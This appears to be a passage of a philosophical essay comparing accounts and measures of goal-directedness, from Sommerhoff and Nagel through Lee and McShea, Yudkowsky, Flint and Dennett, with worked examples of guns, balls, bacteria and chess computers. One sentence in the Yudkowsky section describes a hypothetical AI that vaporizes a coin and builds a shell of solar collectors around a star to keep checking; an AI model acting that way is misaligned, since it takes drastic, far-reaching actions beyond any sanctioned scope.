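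In the gun table, the target can be at 10 degrees while the gun points at 30, so the two bearings are independent and something has to make them match. Nagel's own example was the body's control of the blood's water content, which stays at about 90 per cent. A person may drink a little, a moderate amount or a lot, and the kidneys may pass any of the same three amounts. All nine combinations are physically possible, as kidney disease shows, but only the matching ones keep the water content at that level. For the ball, the natural pair of variables is its position and the sideways force on it.

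| | Force to the left | No sideways force | Force to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball left of centre | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Ball returns |
| Ball at centre | Cannot occur | Ball stays | Cannot occur |
| Ball right of centre | Ball returns | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

The slope under the ball fixes the direction of the force, so the six mismatched combinations of force and position cannot occur in that bowl. No arrangement is needed to make the force match the position.

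The ball also fails Sommerhoff's definition if we take its starting position and speed as the variables. These are independent, since the ball can start anywhere inside the bowl at any modest speed. But Sommerhoff required mismatched pairs to miss the focal condition, and every pair ends with the ball at the bottom. The stock objection is therefore weaker against him than against Braithwaite or Ashby.

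A leaf snagged by its stem in a stream is a harder case for Sommerhoff's account. The current swings the leaf round until it trails downstream. Suppose that the stem holds while the leaf trails, but would tear if the leaf lay broadside to the current. The current's direction a minute ago explains both its direction now and the direction in which the leaf points. The current's present direction and the leaf's direction are independent, because a child can reach in and turn the leaf sideways for a moment. The leaf stays attached only if its direction matches the current's. Sommerhoff's conditions all hold, with the leaf's direction as the response and its staying attached as the focal condition. He also cannot dismiss the case as one of very low degree, because the leaf lines up with a current from any direction.

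The independence requirement could also exclude machines that should plainly meet it, such as an engine's speed governor, which closes the throttle when the engine runs too fast. Because the governor has some inertia, speed and throttle can disagree for a moment. If an engineer improved it until the throttle responded at once, the speed would fix the throttle position exactly as the ball's position fixes the force on it, and the governor would no longer count as goal-directed. To avoid this, one has to test for independence with the linkage disconnected. But a critic could also "disconnect" the ball by replacing the bowl with a flat plate, so that the ball's position no longer fixes any force. The remaining difference is that the linkage is a separate part, which one can remove while the engine runs on, whereas removing the slope means removing the bowl. This difference is real, but it seems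 to be one of degree.

Another reading of Nagel, reported in Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), is that the ball has no goal because it has no internal mechanism in which several parts respond to one another. This criterion would also exclude the leaf, but using it means giving up on recognising purpose from behaviour alone. It also leaves open how many parts are enough. In a simple thermostat, for example, a single strip of metal both detects the temperature and acts on it, by bending as it cools and closing a switch.

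McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects to a stronger version of the same idea. In his account, Nagel required a mechanism complex enough that one could not attribute its action simply to natural laws, with the speed governor as the example. McShea replies that the governor obeys natural laws, as did the factory that made it, and that there seems to be no principled line between lawlike and nonlawlike processes. He is right if the line is meant to separate things that obey physical law from things that do not. But his objection does not defeat the independence requirement, which concerns whether a particular pair of values can occur together. The gun and the ball differ in that respect, although both obey physics.

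Mayr distinguished *teleomatic* processes, such as a falling rock or a cooling piece of iron, which simply follow natural laws, from *teleonomic* ones, which a built-in program controls. A similar distinction would deny the ball a goal because it can only roll down. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) accept that goals seem to require the possibility of failure. Most acorns never become oaks, and lions miss more gazelles than they catch. But Babcock and McShea argue that failure is possible even if past events determine everything that happens, because what matters is freedom relative to something in particular. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon can move anywhere inside it even if physical laws dictate each collision. If this is right, we cannot deny the ball a goal just because physics settles its path, since physics may settle the torpedo's path as well.

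McShea's own theory counts many more things as goal-directed. He holds that nearly all goal-directed things move within a larger *field* that guides them, such as a chemical gradient around food, the sound spreading from a ship, or the earth's magnetism, which leads a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched. He concludes that most of the large trends biologists have proposed in the history of life, including those driven by natural selection, would count as goal-directed to some degree. Flint's definition of optimization also covers simple physical cases, such as a ball in a valley. Anyone who accepts such cases no longer needs Nagel's requirement, but has to explain why the ball seems so different from the turtle. The most promising explanation is that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

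### Persistence and plasticity in numbers

Lee and McShea devised two measures of those degrees for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They gave up looking for necessary and sufficient conditions.

*Persistence*, in their sense, is a bias towards the goal after chance has been subtracted. If an entity makes *N* moves, of which *G* bring it nearer to the goal, and a randomly moving entity in the same place would move nearer with probability *R*, then persistence is

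*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

An entity that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0 on average. On an open line *R* is 0.5, but elsewhere it depends on the surroundings. For a finger that can move only along the lines of a grid, *R* falls to 0.25 where just one of the four possible moves leads nearer the goal. In a corner, every available move may lead nearer. *R* is then 1 and persistence is undefined, because nothing the entity did could distinguish it from a random mover.

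Lee and McShea changed the older meaning of *plasticity*. Sommerhoff and Nagel had asked whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points. But on a line or a flat surface without boundaries, even an entity that wanders at random eventually arrives, as the mouse in the maze did. Lee and McShea therefore ask how much further an entity travels when it starts further away. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and define plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the line's slope. For an entity that always heads straight for the goal, *S* and *Q* are both 1.

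Lee and McShea first applied the measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted the moves in each direction. In the second experiment, a person with one finger on a metal plate searched for a hidden source of heat. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimetres apart, and the search took place 40 times with the source in different positions.

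| | Persistence | Slope | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, nearer goal line | About 0.04 along most of the channel | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| *E. coli*, further goal line | About 0.04 along most of the channel | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Person searching for heat | 0.08 to 0.47, out to 11–12 grid units | 5.67 | 0.18 |

The two goal lines cross the channel at arbitrary positions, and the further one is closer to the high concentration. A persistence of 0.04 means that about 52 moves in 100 went towards the chemical and 48 went away from it. The person was most persistent within about four grid units of the source, the average distance at which he began to feel the heat. Beyond that he could only search, but he still did better than chance, probably because he could see the edges of the plate and chose to cover new ground.

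Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacterium combined low persistence with high plasticity and the person showed the reverse. The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. Lee and McShea warn that the bacterium and the person can't be meaningfully compared because the two experiments were so different, and that warning also applies to using the comparison as evidence that the components are partly independent.

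Another reason for doubt is that plasticity and persistence are mathematically the same quantity on an open line with steps of equal length. Take a walker that steps towards the goal with probability 0.52 and away from it with probability 0.48. It gains 0.04 units per step on average, so it needs 25 steps for each unit of starting distance. The slope is therefore 25 and the plasticity is 1/25, or 0.04, the same as its persistence. Lee and McShea treat the channel as a line, yet the bacteria's plasticity came out more than ten times as high as their persistence.

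Some of that gap may come from moves of unequal length, and some from the use of medians, which a few very long paths hardly affect. But much of it probably comes from which bacteria were counted, since Lee and McShea could calculate plasticity only from those that reached the goal line while on camera. They acknowledge that this may underrepresent bacteria with distant starts and long paths, but see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope. That seems too hopeful, because slow bacteria that start far away are the most likely to drop out of the record before they arrive. Leaving them out would make the line flatter and the plasticity higher.

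The person's score has a smaller flaw of the opposite kind. Lee and McShea measured his starting distance in a straight line but counted his path in steps along the grid. A source three points up and three across is 4.2 units away but takes at least six steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could score as low as 0.71.

Their better evidence that persistence and plasticity can differ is a thought experiment. One person keeps moving towards his goal in fine zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer, so he is persistent but takes a very long path. Another drifts about most of the time and occasionally makes a long dash straight at the goal. The two measures differ only when steps vary in length or go sideways, as they do here.

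Neither measure solves the problem of the ball in a bowl, and Lee and McShea do not claim otherwise. They set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. In a bowl of treacle, the ball creeps to the bottom without overshooting. Every move brings it nearer by the shortest path, so it scores 1 on both measures, far above the bacterium. A frictionless pendulum spends half its time approaching the lowest point and half leaving it, so its persistence is 0. These scores describe the shape of a path. They don't show whether something in the system had to match a circumstance that might have been different, the feature Sommerhoff used to distinguish the gun from the ball.

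### The dispute over biological agency

Biologists have recently been arguing again over whether to attribute goals to living things, now under the name of agency. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2024), DiFrisco and Gawne discuss the idea that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity. They reject as theoretically unsound the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity, and argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco has since told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a kind of hidden self-awareness to all life.

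The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such claims would need strong proof but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne criticise too broad a range of views. Their criticism does not apply to Sommerhoff, who offered directive correlation as a physical relation that ordinary mechanisms can produce, and who thought natural selection was one of the processes that give rise to it. One can accept everything DiFrisco and Gawne say about evolved feedback and still measure how wide a range of circumstances an organism's responses match.

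Their criticism is a bigger problem for anyone who expects such measurements to lead to discoveries, because they also deny that there is any empirical evidence that the agency perspective can advance experimental research. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) defends goal-directedness as an approach that experiments can test and that should help to reveal new capabilities. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) argues more modestly that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a step-by-step account, need less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, though it may also leave things out. *E. coli* illustrates both the benefits and the limitation. "It is heading for the chemical" correctly predicts where the bacteria will tend to gather, and might prompt someone to look for the sensor, but only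 the account of runs and tumbles explains why 48 of every 100 moves go the other way.

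## Measures that score outcomes and their robustness

Lee and McShea compared each move with what a random mover would have done. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison once, at the end, and ignores the path. He ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, counts those at least as good as the one the system reached, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

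optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If a gun can point in three directions and only one gives a hit, a hit scores 1.58 bits, because only one of the three outcomes is at least as good as a hit. A miss scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good as a miss.

The calculation needs a preference order. If someone has bribed the gunner to miss, a hit scores 0 and a miss scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three directions miss and both are equally good.

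The measure also needs a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. Counting the outcomes treats them all as equally likely, but Yudkowsky allows other weightings. Suppose the gun has a stiff mounting that, left alone, settles at 20 degrees eight times in ten, at 10 degrees once in ten and at 30 degrees once in ten. Hitting a target at 10 degrees then scores 3.32 bits, and hitting one at 20 degrees scores only 0.32. The score also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we count 36 equally likely directions around the circle instead of three, the same hit scores 5.17 bits.

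### What the bits leave out

If the target stands at 20 degrees, a gun aimed by a gunner and a gun welded at 20 degrees both hit it, and both score 1.58 bits. To separate them, we have to move the target, as Sommerhoff's definition requires, and treat a series of shots as one outcome. With one shot at each of the three target positions, the gunner hits three times. Random pointing would do that in one series out of 27, so he scores 4.75 bits. The welded gun hits exactly once, and random pointing would do at least as well in 19 series out of 27, so it scores 0.51 bits. The formula can therefore detect that the gun matches the target, but only if somebody chooses to vary the target's position.

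Yudkowsky interprets the bits as how surprised we should be by such a good outcome if no optimizer were present, and concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. One reader objected that this repeats a common mistake about statistical significance. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The reader is right, because the bits measure how small a target the system hit, and to weigh the evidence we also need the probability of that outcome if an optimizer is present, which the formula leaves out.

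A small target can be easy to hit. Another reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet most people would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we immediately think of a short program that does it, but that it would be the harder task for somebody who could only try strings at random. He distinguishes optimization power from how impressive a solution is to a human, and from intelligence, which he defines as *efficient* optimization across many domains.

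Under this measure, protecting an outcome also adds nothing to the score. In an example from the same discussion, an AI's only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It scores about one bit, because an ordinary toss would have avoided heads half the time.

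Yudkowsky mentions disturbance when he discusses whether to describe something as an optimizer, but his formula does not include it. He expects this description to work better than a mechanical one when our disturbances make a system's intermediate steps unpredictable but leave a narrow final outcome predictable. This is close to the older idea of plasticity.

### Reaching a target from anywhere in a basin

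Flint defines optimization entirely by that kind of predictability. In *The ground of optimization*, a configuration is an arrangement of the whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing. An optimizing system tends to move from a larger set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a small set, its *target configuration set*. It must also keep tending towards the same target set despite *perturbations*, which are changes made to the system along the way.

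His first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by looking for the number *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)². Starting from a guess of 1, it works out the slope there, moves the guess slightly downhill, and repeats. The first step takes it to 1.004, and it eventually reaches 1.414. If we interrupt the program and overwrite the current guess with 3, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable mid-calculation.

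The program Flint prints has a smaller basin than the one he gives, which is every number the computer can store. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program converges on −1.414, the negative square root of two. If we overwrite it with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once. With 100, the next guess is about −3,899 and the guesses then grow without limit. Starting values between 0.001 and 15 lead to the right answer, so the program still fits the definition. But even for a program of a few lines, one has to work out or test where the basin ends.

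One of his counterexamples is a satellite in orbit. If something nudges it, it moves into a slightly different orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Later in the essay, he contradicts this by listing a satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states in which a system eventually settles, and including the states of that loop in the target set. The earlier passage is right for a satellite that meets no air resistance, because nearby paths do not converge on its orbit as they would on a limit cycle. If thin air slows the satellite, it spirals down and ends up on the ground from a wide range of orbits. The satellite is then an optimizing system of the same kind as a ball in a valley, with "on the ground" as the target.

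Flint also uses the definition to answer Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a bottle cap is an optimizer. Under Flint's definition it is not, because the water started inside the bottle and a molecule placed outside would have no tendency to return, so the target set and the basin are the same size. A measure of improbability might count the cap as an optimizer, because it keeps all the water inside, and arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny share of those in which each molecule may be inside or outside.

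The two measures give similar results for the universe as a whole. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder, but nearly all possible arrangements of matter are close to maximum disorder anyway. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because the target fills almost the entire basin. In Yudkowsky's formula, the fraction would be close to one and the score close to zero.

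### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems. One is *robustness*, which is how many aspects of the system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it is heading. A ball rolling in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone changes its position or speed, but not if someone turns it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot can lift the ball over. Flint places the ball alone and the ball with the robot on a continuous scale of increasing robustness.

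Flint's own discussion shows that a single scale of robustness is too simple. The robot adds ways for the system to fail, because it has a memory that can be corrupted and the ball alone does not. One flipped bit might disable the robot, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how we weigh barriers against flipped bits, and Flint gives no rule for doing so. We can safely rank one system above another only if it withstands everything the other does and more.

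*Duality* is how clearly we can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. A robot moving a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase. A tree grows towards a limited set of full-grown shapes, even if someone cuts it off at the base, but no single part of it does the optimizing. Flint rejects DNA as the optimizing part because it does nothing without the rest of the cell. Filan asks whether a person's liver optimizes that person's income, and Flint says it does not. The person needs a liver to earn money, but that does not make the liver the part that pursues money.

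*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

Retargetability is the most useful of the three for the old problem of the ball in a bowl. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its setting, which Powers called the reference signal, while the sensor, switch and heater stay as they were. The ball has no such setting. Testing for retargetability can therefore detect something like a stored goal without determining what it means to the system. Flint nonetheless accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system and does not use the test to exclude it. He also says that optimizing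 systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents, and gives the tree as an example of an optimizing system that is not a goal-directed agent. By his own account, then, his definition of an optimizing system is too broad to define goal-directedness.

### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

A review posted beneath *The ground of optimization* objects that the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin only moves it to another point from which it tends towards the target. Without the clause, the reviewer argues, the definition is just that of an *attractor*, a standard idea in the mathematical theory of systems that change over time. Flint says that the two concepts are very close.

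The objection is correct if a configuration includes everything that affects what the system does next. Flint's configurations are supposed to, since he insists on describing the whole physical system. A barrier across the valley is therefore no exception, because a ball above the barrier is a configuration outside the basin unless a robot is there to help.

People rarely work with such complete descriptions, though, and the clause does add something to a partial one. Suppose we describe the square-root program only by its current guess. Changing the guess to 3 does no lasting harm while the program is running, but after it has finished, the same change leaves a wrong answer in memory. We therefore need to know when someone may interfere, as well as which guesses lead to the target. Repeated disturbances can also keep a system from reaching its target without ever pushing it out of the basin.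 In another of Flint's examples, a team of builders replaces any walls that an intruder removes at night. If the intruder removed walls as fast as they built them, the house would never be finished. The definition requires only that the builders keep tending towards a finished house, which they still would.

The objection also affects the older accounts, which listed plasticity and persistence as separate marks of a goal. In a system whose state we know completely, reaching the goal from every state in some region guarantees recovery from any single push that does not move the system out of that region. A biologist watching a salmon can find one mark without the other, because she sees where the fish is but not what is going on inside it. The distinction between the two marks is therefore partly due to the observer's incomplete knowledge.

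The reviewer's other main complaint is that the definition ignores learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, bacteria count as optimizing for infection, and runaway global warming counts as optimizing for higher temperatures. Sommerhoff had a simpler version of the requirement, in which a gunner has to hit the target wherever it stands and finds out where it is by looking. The ball has nothing to find out, because the valley is the same for every starting position in its basin.

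### Later versions and the choice of baseline

Flint's definition doesn't use probabilities, but it still depends on a baseline because it requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that comparing sizes implicitly treats all configurations as equally likely. If the system would probably have been in the target set anyway, its arrival there doesn't indicate optimisation, however few configurations the set contains. Comparing probabilities instead of sizes fixes this. The revised definition is closer to Yudkowsky's because the target must be improbable, but it still requires the system to move towards the target from anywhere in the basin.

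*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure explicit by replacing the count of outcomes with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A score of two bits then means that the default would have done at least as well one time in four. This also works when there are infinitely many outcomes. The post scores an action by the average number of bits over the outcomes it may lead to, so the score depends less on luck.

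We can apply this to the gun by letting the target stand at each of the three bearings equally often and taking random pointing as the default.

| Gun | Share of hits | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner who always hits | 1 | 1.58 |
| Gunner with an unsteady hand | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| Gun welded at 20° | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Gun pointed at random | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The average separates the gunner from the welded gun, which a single outcome could not do. But random pointing is the default, and it still averages 0.53 bits, because a hit has a positive score and no miss has a negative one. Giving the default a score of zero would require subtracting its average from every row.

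*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries a version that uses utilities, because a ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another, but this version is less successful. It sets the worst outcome's utility to zero and calculates what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best scores 0.93 bits and the middle one scores 0, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. The middle one would also score 0 if its utility were 1, so the new version fails to distinguish the cases it was introduced to distinguish.

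The post rejects this version for another reason: it depends too much on the worst outcome. It claims that adding a catastrophe with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low. The score does depend on the worst outcome, but adding a catastrophe at −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.93 to 1.58 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's ranking would have given. The catastrophe is so bad that the differences between the other outcomes hardly matter. The formula still lets an outcome that cannot happen change the score, which is a good reason to reject it.

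John Wentworth proposed another way to connect utility with bits, by converting a utility function into a probability distribution so that high-utility outcomes take fewer bits to describe. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that one extra bit then equals one extra unit of utility. The units of utility are arbitrary, but writing the value of a hit as 10 instead of 1 multiplies the advantage of hitting, in bits, by ten.

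None of these versions includes a rule for choosing the default. In the comments on the post, one reader complained that nothing would count as an optimizer for a person who knew everything, because that person would never be surprised. Another answered that the surprise is meant to be calculated assuming no optimizer is present. That answer works for the gun, because even someone who knows the gunner is there can calculate how often an unattended gun would hit, and an experimenter can send the gunner away and see where the gun settles. It works less well where the meaning of "no optimizer" is unclear, as with a tree, since it is hard to say what would remain of the tree if we removed whatever was optimizing. A third commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the surroundings, and finding the right one may be most of the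 problem.

The earlier post *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether a fully defined and agreed measure existed. More than a decade later, the formulas show the baseline more clearly, but choosing one is no easier.

### How the measures compare with directive correlation

Sommerhoff's definition has four parts, and each measure keeps a different selection of them.

| Sommerhoff | In the gun example | Yudkowsky | Flint |
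|---|---|---|---|
| Coenetic variable | Target's bearing when the gunner sights it | Absent | Part of the starting configuration |
| Circumstance | Target's bearing when he fires | Not separate from the outcome | Merged into the configuration |
| Response | Gun's bearing when he fires | Not separate from the outcome | Merged into the configuration |
| Focal condition | A hit | Outcomes at least as good as the one reached | Target configuration set |

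Yudkowsky keeps Sommerhoff's focal condition and adds a number for how improbable it was. Calculating this number requires only one outcome and a baseline, whereas Sommerhoff's degree of directive correlation depends on what the gun would do in other circumstances.

Flint's definition keeps the variation in starting conditions. A system made up of the target, the gun and a working gunner has nine combinations of bearings, and from any of them it moves to one of the three that give a hit. The basin is three times the size of the target set, which would again be 1.58 bits. If the gun is welded, the system does not move from a miss towards a hit, so it is not an optimizing system. Flint's definition therefore agrees with Sommerhoff's about both guns.

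The ball fails Sommerhoff's definition but meets Flint's. Flint treats the whole arrangement as a single configuration, so he has no separate response and circumstance to test for a possible mismatch. Duality restores only part of the distinction. It depends on whether we can identify an engine, not on whether what the engine does has to fit circumstances that could have been different.

One advantage of the merger is that it handles a snake's strike without special treatment. The snake still catches the frog if someone moves it before the strike begins, but misses if someone moves it during the strike. In Flint's terms, the basin contains the first configuration but not the second, so there is no need to decide whether an earlier glimpse of the frog counts as feedback.

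Flint's square-root program uses something much like the negative feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required, since the slope at the current guess determines the next correction. But his definition of an optimizing system does not mention signals or any other mechanism, so Taylor's towed torpedo would count as part of such a system, together with the rope and the ship.

### Descent or resemblance

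*The ground of optimization* cites no cybernetician. Flint says he drew strong inspiration from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on agents that are part of the world they act on. He also devotes a section to Eric Drexler's idea of AI as a range of services, many of which are not agents. He mentions a heat regulator, one of the cyberneticians' standard examples, only once, to make the point that we can call a system stable even though it will eventually wear out.

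The evidence therefore suggests that Flint's definition descends from Garrabrant and Demski's work, as he acknowledges, and shares structure with the cybernetic tradition. It matches Nagel's conditions for a goal-directed system too specifically to be merely similar, although it omits Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent. Flint carefully relates his definition to other people's work, so the fact that he doesn't mention the older authors is fairly good evidence that he did not draw on them directly.

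Yudkowsky's silence is weaker evidence, since his essay is a short blog post with no bibliography, but the essay's content supports the same conclusion. He explains his measure through entropy, Bayesian reasoning and message length, which play no part in the accounts of purpose by Rosenblueth and colleagues or by Sommerhoff. His formula includes neither feedback nor the matching of response to circumstance. All three accounts share the idea that hitting a small target calls for an explanation, but that idea is too general to show more than a resemblance.

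Flint and cybernetics may still be connected indirectly. Attractors belong to the mathematics of stability, and Ashby had treated adaptation as stability. Flint could have arrived at similar conditions by starting from the same mathematics, without any influence from Ashby. That would explain why Flint's definition is closest to Ashby's and why both include the ball.

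## The intentional stance and goals as tools of prediction

Flint's definition covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, whether or not it helps to suppose that the ball has a goal. Dennett was interested in when that supposition does help. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways that someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, which he called stances.

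### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Taking the *physical stance* means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A player could in principle trace the energy of each keystroke through the computer until it printed a reply, but this would take far too much work to be practical. People mostly take this stance towards computers that have broken down, for example to predict that a computer full of flood water won't work.

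From the *design stance*, we predict what a thing will do by assuming that it has a certain design and will work as designed. Someone who knows the chess program can work out its next move from its instructions without knowing what the computer is made of. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. To predict what the clock will do when it is pumped full of liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

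By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could still predict a program's move from the *intentional stance*, by working out the best move for a machine that wanted to win and knew the position. This stance can fail in more ways than the design stance, because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. The prediction also depends on what information we attribute to the machine. Its best move may be different if we assume it knows that its opponent has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

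Someone playing against a machine can choose not to take the intentional stance, but will probably lose. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### What a system ought to believe and want

*True Believers* sets out the method in steps. We first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that the system will do it.

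We assume the system believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman in a crowded room could count the people wearing glasses, but she usually has no reason to, so we do not assume she knows the number. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he seems to see one. We first attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then for whatever the system believes will help it get them. Bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation.

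Dennett's 1971 example is a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about experiments on mice. The first observer in the two-cell example predicted her mouse in much the same way, but she was willing to accept any goal that fitted its behaviour. Under Dennett's stricter rules, if the mouse always ran from the cheese, she would have to look for a special explanation, such as an earlier poisoning, before concluding that it wanted to avoid food.

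An observer also has to infer beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett says that this circularity defeated Tolman's attempts to define such terms by observable operations. Dennett instead assumes that a system generally has the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He justifies this by natural selection, since a species whose members mostly responded inappropriately to their surroundings would not have survived. The justification is only approximate, because selection adapts organisms to the surroundings of their ancestors. For example, a moth circling a lamp gets nothing it needs, because its ancestors evolved in a world without lamps.

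### Why predictability is supposed to be enough

In 1971, Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs, only that ascribing beliefs to it yields good predictions. Ten years later he went further and argued that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way. The argument in *True Believers* runs roughly as follows:

1. Treating a system as a rational agent predicts some systems well. It works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time, and it works at least slightly on thermostats.
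2. How well it would work on a given system is an objective fact. People choose whether to try it, but not whether it succeeds.
3. There is no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find it handy to treat as if they did.
4. Looking for inner representations of the world does not supply such a line, because an inner state counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can predict in this way.
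5. A believer is therefore just a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation says it believes.

The same reasoning applies to desires, and so to goals.

The thermostat is the main support for the third premise. It is too generous to credit it with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because it has no concept of a boiler, and the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about this room only because someone connected it to this room's boiler.

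Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it must be cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else, until we cannot imagine another setting in which it would work. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat and about this room, although real belief did not begin at any single step.

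A gradual series like this makes any sharp line look arbitrary. It does not prove that its two ends are alike, and Dennett accepts that the difference in degree between a thermostat and a person is enormous. The fourth premise is easier to resist, because he asserts it with little argument. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. Someone with that view can reply that people are predictable because of those structures, and that a system without them would only be imitating a believer. Dennett thinks some version of Fodor's hypothesis will probably prove correct for people, but that it could have been false and we would still have had beliefs.

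### The Martians and the lectern

Robert Nozick objected to the second premise. Suppose Martians understand physics so well that they can predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would have no use for the intentional stance. It would then seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they may not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett uses this plasticity, long taken as a mark of purpose, as evidence that the broker's behaviour has a pattern that a list of particle movements leaves out.

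He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, and we hear her say that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every junction and near-collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

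Dennett's claim that these patterns are visible only from the intentional stance seems too strong. A Martian could rerun his calculation with slightly different finger movements and find that the order still goes through. But he would be discovering the same pattern by a slower method, so the answer to Nozick, that the pattern doesn't depend on who is looking, still stands.

The opposite worry is that the intentional stance works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. If we say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and made up the belief and desire to fit, so the stance gave us no predictive power.

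Dennett's test for excluding the lectern is hard to reconcile with his answer to Nozick. The lectern fails because the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict it. But the stance gives the Martians no new power to predict us, so by the same test they would have to exclude us too. Dennett needed a test that did not depend on what the observer could already predict.

### What makes a pattern real

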